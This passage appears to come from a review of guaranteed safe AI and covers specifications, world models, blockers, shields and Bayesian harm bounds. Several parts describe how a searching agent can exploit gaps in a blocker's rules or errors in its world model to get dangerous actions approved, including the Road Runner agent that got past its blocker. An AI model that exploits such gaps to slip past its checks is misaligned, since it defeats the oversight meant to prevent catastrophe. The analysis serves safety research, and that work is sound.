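That limit is an example of what Dalrymple and colleagues call a conservative rule, one meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. At the extreme, a rule could require that an agent have no incentive to influence the outside world or to learn anything about it. If such a rule really is sufficient, it misses no catastrophe, but it also blocks nearly everything an agent is useful for.

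Milder versions are more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a given area or after a given time. The synthesiser's rule is easy to write, but it would block some legitimate research on the listed pathogens. It is also no longer sufficient to prevent catastrophe, because it doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

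Designers could also limit an agent's side effects by capping how much it may change the world compared with some baseline, without specifying which changes are bad. Such a cap blocks large benefits along with large harms. If the baseline is doing nothing, for example, preventing a national blackout counts as a large change. The cap can also miss harms that start small. A vial of DNA changes the world very little on the day it arrives, and the verifier can count its later effects only if the world model predicts them. Designers must also choose what to measure, because a cap on the number of computers affected does not limit the number of patients affected.

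Level 4 of the scale replaces the undefined word with a neural network. For the research agent, the formula might be

G ¬dangerous(s)

where ¬ means "not", s is the sequence on order, and a network trained on examples decides what is dangerous. *Agents as Software* (2026) includes predicates of this kind, in natural language or in a mix of neural networks and logic, in its research agenda for specifying agents. As with *ShieldAgent*, the result is only as reliable as the model that feeds the logic. The network blocks harmless sequences that resemble dangerous ones and misses dangerous ones that resemble nothing in its training data.

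A low error rate gives little protection against an agent that searches through many action sequences. If the network misses one dangerous sequence in a million, an agent that tries a billion dangerous sequences will find about a thousand that pass. The Atari agent in Road Runner got past its blocker in much the same way. More examples don't fully solve the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that when a system tries to learn what people want from their behaviour or judgements, most kinds of data fit several answers, even if the amount of data is infinite.

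A verifier can use many weighted specifications instead of trusting one. Suppose there are 100 candidates with a weight of 1% each, and an action is certain to be catastrophic according to one and harmless according to the rest. Its average risk is 1%. If the limit is 0.1%, the verifier blocks the action, so a single candidate, even a badly written one, is enough to block an action. If the limit is 5%, the verifier permits it, and would do so even if five candidates correctly classified it as catastrophic. No limit protects against a danger that all the candidates omit, and candidates written by the same people or the same AI model may well omit the same dangers.

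Several candidate specifications are still useful before the agent starts work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two specifications give different verdicts. People could then decide which verdict is right, if they can judge the case.

### Specifications written by AI

AI systems can also write the specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reviews the evidence for ordinary software. Language models wrote conditions that a function's output should meet, and on a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, these conditions caught one bug in eight. The TiCoder system asks the programmer about cases where the request is ambiguous. If the request is for the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether 2 should appear twice when both lists contain it twice. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct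 judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

TiCoder works because the developer knows the right answer once the question is specific enough. Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. For the DNA order, the equivalent question would be whether a particular sequence should pass, and the overseers don't know the answer.

A specification can also be true of every correct program and still be far too weak. Lahiri describes one for the same task that requires only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty list always satisfies it. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an automated test found the gap by checking whether wrong outputs would pass.

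*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to specifications for 164 small programming tasks. A specification had to accept all the correct examples, about 756 per task, and none of ten wrong ones. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of tasks and the worst on 1%. These figures probably understate the models' ability, because a specification also failed if the software couldn't find the proofs. Even when human experts wrote the specifications, the best model could prove for only 30% of tasks that all the correct examples passed.

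A blocker faces a harder test because the thing it reviews may be faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail. Only 24 to 26% of the 903 faulty programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful.

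Most of the other specifications were invalid, wrong or impossible to classify, and the faulty program usually failed anyway. It passed in about 7% of attempts. In 60% of those cases the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and in the rest the specification was too weak to expose it. Letting the models revise their work raised the share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it, and its share fell further in the rounds after the first. Wang, Chen and colleagues had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have come out since, so the success rates would probably be higher today. The copying is more worrying, because a dangerous plan could influence the rule meant to stop it.

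It would be safer to write the specification before anyone sees the action, but verification is then less likely to succeed. For correct programs, only 9% of specifications written without the code passed verification, compared with 18% of those written with it. But much of what was missing from the specifications written without the code was detail that helps with a proof, such as facts about memory and loops. In guaranteed safe AI, the agent could supply that detail with its proof.

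Software can also repair a specification during operation. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated mine. Its pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action obeys both rules.

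The software detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. It then checks whether any shield can still keep all the rules and, if none can, weakens a rule as well. In the mine, the new rule was to pump when the water is high and there is no methane. Agents with this adaptive shield succeeded in every test episode, while agents with fixed shields succeeded in none. In a version of Seaquest where oxygen suddenly ran out twice as fast, the adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every episode, while fixed shields based on the old assumption almost always failed.

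In the mine, however, success meant obeying the repaired rules, which let the water rise for as long as methane is present. That may be the right choice, but it trades one disaster against another, and a program made it. The repair also begins only after an assumption has failed, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may no longer hold by then. A blocker of catastrophic actions could use the same method to propose changes to its rules, but people should approve any weaker rule in advance.

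### Is catastrophe easier to specify than good behaviour?

Catastrophe is in most ways easier to specify than good behaviour. Good behaviour involves trade-offs among everything people value, whereas a ban on catastrophe needs only a few outcomes and a threshold for each. People also disagree much less about catastrophe than about harm in general. They argue about whether a waiter who gets no tip has been harmed, but hardly anyone disputes that a thousand deaths are a catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule for a whole system can be simple even when the system's parts cannot be defined. For example, "the car hits nobody" is easy to formalise, although nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

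Vagueness also does less damage if designers can set the limit well short of disaster without blocking many useful actions. A power grid allows this because normal operation keeps the frequency far from the point of collapse. DNA orders don't, at least when judged by sequence alone, because a vaccine may use a pathogen's own genes, which can make a valuable order look very much like a deadly one.

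On the other hand, a catastrophe specification has to be more complete than an assistant's instructions, which are good enough if they cover 99% of cases. A blocker that covers 99% of the routes to disaster may offer little protection against an agent that searches for the rest. A rule that forbids the outcome avoids listing the routes, but the world model then has to predict which actions lead to that outcome, and this is even harder when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, one line could forbid the research agent from placing any order likely to make a thousand people ill, but the verifier would still have to identify which sequences do that.

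## How accurate the world model must be

A rule against making a thousand people ill relies on the world model to predict who will fall ill. The model's acceptable error rate depends on how long the guarantee must last and how hard the agent searches for plans.

### From black boxes to the laws of physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

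| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the agent's design |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking that it takes known scientific models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, perhaps written with AI's help, that human experts have fully audited |
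| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

DreamerV3, the learned model behind the shield for Seaquest, is at level 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safe World Models* why good predictions are not enough at this level. A model that learns only what helps it predict reward can treat two situations as the same even when an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

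If a language model writes the world model as a program, as Delgrange proposes, people can at least read it. Dalrymple and colleagues place this method at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program, and expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty. They place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That rating seems generous, since few engineering models come with a proof from physics.

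Level 5 restricts the specification to properties that don't depend on what the world is like, such as whether an order contains a sequence on a given list. Whether the order makes anybody ill does depend on the world, so checking that requires a model. A single blocker can mix levels, with strong models of its own equipment and weaker ones of the people it affects.

### A model can be vague but not wrong

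*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* states that a world model can be accurate without being exact if it is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows at least everything the real system can do. For example, a model that puts tomorrow's temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

The toy power grid shows what vagueness costs. Its proof did not cover a failed power station that shifts the frequency by 0.12 hertz a second. To cover this case, the modeller can let the disturbance w be anything up to 0.12 in either direction, instead of 0.05. The old controller, which removed a fifth of the deviation x every second, then fails the check, because disturbances in one direction can push the deviation towards 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6, past the limit of 0.5. The agent has to propose a stronger controller, such as

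next x = 0.7x + w

If the deviation is at most 0.4, the deviation a second later is at most 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.4, so it never reaches 0.5. The grid is now safe against the failure, but the stronger correction probably requires more equipment on standby. If the modeller widens w to 0.5, the model would still be sound but useless. No controller could pass, because one disturbance could reach the limit even if the controller had removed the whole deviation a second earlier.

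Engineers can also keep a simpler model and prove a stricter rule about it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the general method. If the model's frequency is always within 0.1 hertz of the real frequency, a proof that the modelled deviation stays below 0.4 hertz shows that the real deviation stays below 0.5 hertz. The method requires a great deal of computation for large systems.

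People disagree about whether a model can be both sound and useful outside such well-understood systems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he described the claim that a model can be both as "risible" and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. The post itself limits the approach to areas with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots.

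### Probabilities known only within a range

A shield based on a model that lists everything possible often blocks too much, and exact probabilities are hard to get. An *interval Markov decision process* is a compromise that gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that these limits can come from data, and that the specification then has to hold for the worst-case probabilities within them.

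Suppose an agent wants to run the grid with thinner reserves. Operators have records of 1,000 comparable hours with reserves that thin. The grid came under strain in 20 of them and never blacked out. The simplest estimates are a 2% chance of strain and a 0% chance that strain leads to a blackout, which makes the risk zero. But with the usual 95% confidence limits, the chance of strain could be as high as 3.1%, and the chance that strain leads to a blackout could be as high as 17%. The worst case is

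0.031 × 0.17 ≈ 0.005

or about one blackout every 200 hours. The estimate of zero came from having seen only 20 strained hours.

Data from more hours under strain would narrow the range, but operators try to avoid such hours. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, argues that this is typical of power, cooling and chemical plants, where careful operators stay out of the states whose data would improve a model most.

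If an event's probability range starts at zero, the data don't show whether the event is possible. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that verification then becomes similar to a game against an opponent. If every range runs from 0 to 1, verification is the same safety game that software solves to compute an absolute shield.

Several recent methods build interval models from data, with a stated level of confidence in the result. Each also needs some knowledge that the data can't supply. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) requires a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states. Without that limit, measurements at two frequencies would give no information about the frequencies in between. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and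 Soudjani, 2026) cuts memory use by a factor of up to 23 by estimating each variable separately instead of every combination. This works only if the variables' next values are independent once the current state and action are known. On a real grid, a storm can bring down several lines at once, so the lines would be independent only if the model included the storm.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses such connections. If the same wind affects every square of a drone's map, flights over one square also narrow the probability ranges for the others. This method, too, requires someone to know in advance which probabilities share a cause.

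### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what an imperfect model does to a guarantee. Let ε be the highest probability that the model is wrong at any one step, given that it has been right so far. If the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A model with ε = 0.0001 is right at least 99.99% of the time. Over 10,000 steps, the proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). To keep the total risk near 0.001, ε has to be about 0.001 / 10,000, or one in ten million.

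For an agent that adjusts the grid every second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so keeping the total risk the same over a year requires an ε of about three in 100 billion.

These figures are pessimistic because the formula counts every error as a disaster, when many are harmless. If the toy grid is close to its target frequency, it can absorb one shock larger than the model allows, and the controller will bring it back. But the overseers can't rely on this unless someone has shown that the errors will be harmless.

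Testing can't realistically establish an ε of one in ten million either, since that would take about 30 million steps without an error. It is more promising to widen the model until only very unusual events fall outside it. Verifying over shorter periods also helps, as does a monitor that hands control to a backup when observations contradict the model.

### When the agent searches for plans

An agent can search for errors in the world model just as it can search for gaps in the specification. Suppose that one plan in a million is both dangerous and wrongly certified as safe, and that the agent would prefer it to the honest alternatives. If the agent searches through ten million independent plans, the probability that it finds at least one of these is

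1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

To bring this down to 0.001, the error rate has to fall to one plan in ten billion. Real plans resemble each other, so ten million of them count as fewer independent tries. But the dangerous plans are often the ones that score well on the agent's objective. For example, a power grid agent rewarded for low costs favors plans with thin reserves, and a world model that underestimates swings in demand makes those plans look safe.

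Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a reinforcement learning policy trained inside an imperfect model can learn to exploit transitions that the model gets wrong, earning high rewards that don't carry over to reality. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner had to move cubes with a simulated robot arm. One of its learned world models predicted that a cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed, so the planner chose grasps that missed. Better search could not fix this, so the researchers ran the planner, collected its failures and retrained both the model and the planner on them. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They could not say when the problem would return. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robots that learn from imagined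 video by giving less weight to the segments that look most hallucinated.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this problem is close to unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. When the agent can vary its policy freely, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or every policy is equally good in the model or in reality. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

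Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is again the model's largest error per step. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than g in both directions if the planning horizon is shorter than

√(g / ε)

With ε = 0.0001 and g = 1, the horizon is 100 steps. To plan 10,000 steps ahead with the same assurance, ε must be below one in 100 million. A blocker only needs to bound the risk of plans, not rank them, so the earlier formula is more relevant. But the theorem shows that a model that predicts well on average can still mislead an optimiser.

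Exploitation isn't always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for an agent swinging up a simulated two-part pendulum and found only small differences, probably because the agent looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. With a pendulum, the next plan can correct a bad move, but replanning doesn't help once a DNA order has arrived.

In these experiments, the agent gained nothing from the model's mistake, since the cube stayed on the table. An agent whose actions are checked by a blocker can gain from such a mistake, because a wrong approval lets it carry out an action that benefits it and that the blocker should have stopped. The agent also needs a copy of the world model to write its proofs, so it can search the copy for errors in private for as long as it likes. Limiting how many plans it may submit would not prevent this search.

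### Certificates for learned models

Several groups have tried to quantify how far people can trust a learned model. Most use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) applies it to a filter that scores each action for danger and blocks those above a threshold. A hazard here is an action after which a backup controller could no longer keep the system safe. The researchers use recorded hazards that were not in the training data to set the threshold so that the filter misses at most a chosen share of new hazards.

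To guarantee a miss rate of δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards. A miss rate of 1% requires 99, and a miss rate of one in ten million requires nearly ten million. Researchers can collect hazards by letting a simulated robot fail, but they cannot collect millions of real blackouts or epidemics.

The new hazards also have to resemble the recorded ones. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the method in a shield that stops a robot from spilling a bottle. It states this assumption as exchangeability, meaning that recorded and new cases could be swapped without changing the statistics. An agent that searches for actions the filter will pass breaks this assumption.

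Other work extends the guarantee to whole sequences of actions. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives a bound that covers both the model's errors and uncertainty about the starting state, provided that the starting states in use come from the same distribution as those in the data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses a learned model to calculate a region in which the system will very probably stay, and includes a test on a real robot handling a rope. Its method also keeps plans close to situations in the training data. This is a sensible way to prevent plans from exploiting the model's errors, but it makes the agent avoid anything new.

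*Certified World Models* (2026) estimates how far ahead a model's predictions hold, based on how quickly small differences grow in the model. The paper applies this method to 15 publicly available models for simulated robots without retraining them. The resulting certificate was too optimistic for some tasks because it accounts for the growth of small errors but not for the model's own bias, which can do more damage where those errors grow slowly.

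Engineers have had a stronger guarantee for decades in a narrower field, data-centre cooling. Ghosh describes simplified cooling models that came with a mathematical limit on their error before anyone acted on a prediction. These limits covered only seconds, and engineers had to calibrate them for each building. Ghosh proposes a test that requires any model controlling a critical system to either predict the result of each proposed action within a certified tolerance or flag that it can't. A blocker could then veto every flagged action. Learned models still mostly lack a reliable way to identify which actions to flag.

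### Can anyone model what DNA does?

Critics have objected most strongly to the DNA order example. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses Andrew Dickson's argument that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body molecule by molecule. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could derive the answer, and the computation would be enormous. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, deliberately simplified bacterium. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

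Critics add that even a perfect set of rules would need data about the starting conditions. In a chaotic system, better data help surprisingly little. If an error doubles every day, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only another ten days. On this view, any guarantee applies only to an approximation of the world. For example, engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but their proofs covered the program rather than the landing itself.

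Defenders of the approach, including Dalrymple's co-author Steve Omohundro, reply that physics already covers everything that matters here. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the best current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. Engineers also use layers of models, such as circuits built on transistors, instead of starting from particles, and they know roughly when each layer is valid. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

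A proof doesn't always need a simulation either, as the barrier function for the toy grid showed. A model needs complete data about the starting conditions only if it has to make exact predictions.

The counterargument is that knowing the basic laws is very different from deriving what happens at larger scales. Nobody could work out from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under pressure. Physicists rely on experiments to choose the right approximations, which differ from one problem to the next. Engineering rules are also meant for engineers who want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse.

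The Rowhammer attack on computer memory shows how a model can fail even when no law of physics is in doubt. Programs normally assume that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. But an attacker who reads certain cells over and over can flip bits in their neighbours through electrical interference, which the programmers' model left out.

The critics seem right that deriving a proof about biology from physics is infeasible. Their claim that only a full simulation will do is less convincing, because a verifier can use an over-approximation to answer an easier question. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking whether a virus can enter human cells. The verifier would pair every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells and model each pair in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus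 in, it can't infect anyone. Ten viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins would make 30,000 pairs, which would take a lot of work to model but far less than simulating a whole body.

The post concedes that this is beyond current abilities and would also rule out some gene therapies. The approach also has gaps. Several proteins can act together, so checking pairs may not be enough. Some toxins kill without any virus, and a disease of wheat can starve people without infecting them. Covering each gap requires another wide margin, which blocks additional useful orders.

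### Does a dangerous AI show that accurate models exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans very reliably, and such an AI must be able to predict the world.

Later theory supports part of this. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to environments that involve chance and that the agent can only partly observe.

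But an agent can be dangerous without knowing everything a blocker needs to know. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no agent short of perfect can keep a fixed level of performance on goals of every length. Its knowledge is uneven, and it can succeed with a completely wrong model of anything its plans don't touch. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They set up n tries of an action and let the agent aim for either exactly r or exactly r + 1 occurrences of some result. The r at which its choice switches reveals the probability it is acting on. If the agent makes no mistakes on these goals, the extracted probability is within

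1 / (2(n + 1))

of the true one. With 49 tries, that is an error of at most 0.01. An error of one in ten million would take about five million tries, for a single transition. The algorithm also uses the true probability to check the agent's answers, so it can't certify a model of something nobody has measured.

A blocker has to be right about every action the agent might propose, while an attacker only has to predict what happens along one route to disaster. An attacker can also use trial and error, so it may need little foresight. Some catastrophes would be accidents. For example, an agent running a power grid can cause a blackout because its model is bad. The argument from capability is therefore strongest for a long plan that has to work the first time, and weak for trial and error or incompetence.

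Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that objections to world models apply to every safety method, because every method relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, which is a real advantage, but some methods need much weaker assumptions than others. People who disable a research agent's DNA ordering tool need to know only whether the agent has another way to get DNA, whereas people who approve its orders one at a time need a model of biology.

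## Estimating harm across many world models

When several world models fit the evidence, a blocker can keep them all, weight each by how well it has predicted the data so far, and veto an action if any sufficiently plausible model predicts a catastrophe. This doesn't require establishing which model is right, but someone has to decide how plausible a model must be before it can block an action.

### Weighting theories by the evidence

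The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each model, or theory, starts with a *prior* weight, which is its plausibility before any data arrive. The software multiplies this weight by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* weights.

Suppose the records of a power grid with thin reserves cover 20 strained hours and no blackouts. Under one theory, a strained hour has a 1% chance of ending in a blackout. Under another, the chance is 10%. Both theories start with a weight of 0.5. The records have a probability of 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82 under the first theory and 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 under the second, so the weights become about 0.87 and 0.13, and 20 hours are too few to dismiss the more pessimistic theory.

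*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one who is right may be outvoted. The committee can avoid underestimating the risk by adopting the highest estimate any member gives. Some theories are less credible than others, though, so a practical method has to ignore those that fit the data too badly.

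Suppose three theories remain about what a DNA order would do.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by plausibility, is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

The cautious estimate is the highest probability among the plausible theories. This is 0.5 if theory C counts as plausible and 0.001 if it doesn't. With a limit of 1%, the blocker would veto the order in the first case and release it in the second. When theory C is excluded, the cautious estimate is also five times lower than the average, because the average still gives some weight to every theory, including C.

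### When the cautious estimate is high enough

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worked out conditions under which the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. They assume a list of theories, possibly infinite, that includes the true one with a prior weight above zero. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. Developers don't have to write a formal rule against it, but they need a process that supplies data about harm. The paper leaves that process to future work.

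The simplest result also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories are identical. The true theory's weight then approaches 1 as data accumulate. The blocker multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. For the DNA order, the products are 0, 0.00009 and 0.005, so the blocker uses theory C's estimate of 0.5. With enough data, the blocker's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so overseers can't tell when they can start relying on the estimate.

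An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because its actions depend on what it has already seen. For this case, the paper uses a more general fact about Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. If the true theory's prior is 0.2, for example, its weight has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.01. A blocker that ignores only theories with very low weights will therefore probably never ignore the true one.

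To apply this, the software ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Theory B's share is 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.09 and theory C's is 0.01, so C counts only if α is 0.01 or less. The theorem requires that

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

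Suppose A, B and C each started with a weight of 1/3. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017. Overseers could set it to 0.015, which excludes C and gives an estimate of 0.001. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, which includes C and gives 0.5. The same order passes at 95% confidence but fails at 99%, and for a catastrophe, overseers would want far more than 99%. Because they don't know which theory is true, they also don't know its prior and have to assume a low one.

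The paper also gives a bound that doesn't require choosing α. This bound is the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the DNA order at 95% confidence, it is 0.005 / 0.017 ≈ 0.3. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 1/3, the bound would be 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories. Each pull pays one point for every paying feature the arm has, plus or minus random noise. If a single payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends.

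The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. Thin reserves are similar for a grid agent rewarded for low costs, because they are cheap but dangerous. The bandit agent tended to choose arms it expected to give high rewards. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 games.

The experiment compared several blockers, each of which vetoed any pull whose estimated risk exceeded a limit. A blocker that used the true theory almost eliminated explosions when the limit was strict, but with a limit of 10% per pull, the machine often exploded. A 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Shields have the same problem when they evaluate each step separately.

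A blocker that averaged over all theories allowed no explosions under strict limits but many under looser ones, and it generally earned less than the blocker that used the true theory. The cautious blocker's results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, it vetoed almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely vetoed anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the averaging blocker.

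Since each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which makes the blocker extremely conservative. With larger values of α, the cautious estimate was still at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe pulls. When the true risk was 50%, the estimate was usually too low.

### If the true theory is missing

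Everything so far assumes the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, the weights shift towards whichever theories fit the data best, and these can all be wrong about the one action that matters. For example, programmers' models of computer memory all left out the interference behind the Rowhammer attack, so choosing the most cautious of them would not have helped.

One remedy is to make the list of models enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows any causal model that can be expressed in words, mathematics or code, with a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the description. This covers every known scientific theory, but it makes the cautious rule almost unusable. If each extra bit of description halves the prior and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10^−301, and α has to be even smaller.

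A theory could match the best available theory of biology except that it predicts order number 5,000 will start an epidemic. No data can refute this theory before order 5,000 arrives. If the exception takes 50 bits to describe, the new theory has about 10^−15 of the original's weight, which is tiny but still far more than α. Someone could write such a theory for every order, so the blocker would veto every order.

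Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour. This works only if the mentor knows which actions are harmless, and humans lack that knowledge when they cannot assess the actions. Averaging harm estimates across world models avoids the excessive caution, because each far-fetched model adds almost nothing to the total, but it gives up the guarantee.

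*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the blocker estimates a range for the probability of harm. The blocker allows an action only if the top of the range is low enough, and otherwise vetoes it or defers the decision. Deferring to people helps only if they can get information that the blocker lacks.

### From harm bounds to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) expanded the idea into a plan for a whole AI system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system is meant to be highly intelligent but to have no goals of its own.

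Yoshua Bengio, the lead researcher, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build it. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, and its immediate goal was a guardrail (its word for a blocker) that attaches to existing AI models. The 2025 plan was to make an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model to estimate worst-case risks. The long-term plan is to train a new model from scratch, so that it doesn't pick up human drives by imitating human text.

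Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe the Predictor, a neural network at the core of the long-term design. It differs from an ordinary language model in two main ways.

The first is *contextualization*. Software labels each item of training data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something a particular source said. If a website contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the Predictor learns only that the claim was made there, and has to estimate separately whether it is true.

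The other is *consequence-invariance*, which means training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of past data, so training doesn't reward it for making a forecast come true.

Even a system that only answers questions can change what happens through its forecasts, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists among the basic problems of such systems. Suppose a blackout has a 10% chance if no forecast is released, and operators respond to each percentage point in a forecast by adding enough reserves to cut the risk by half a point. A forecast of 10% would then be wrong, because the operators' response would lower the risk to 5%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues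 have the surrounding software look for a forecast that stays correct after release, which here is about 6.7%. If several forecasts qualify, the software can choose the safest.

The guardrail similarly queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The same test can apply to an agent's proposed action, with the system taking a safe default action instead of withholding an answer.

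The paper measures the increase in risk in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, going from one in a million to one in ten thousand is about as large a step as going from 1% to 50%. This suits catastrophes because the guardrail can react while the absolute risk is still small. The paper approximates the average over theories rather than using the cautious maximum. For the DNA order, the average of 0.005 would be an increase of about 8.5 in log-odds over a background risk of one in a million, so a strict threshold would still block the order.

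### What the 2026 paper proves

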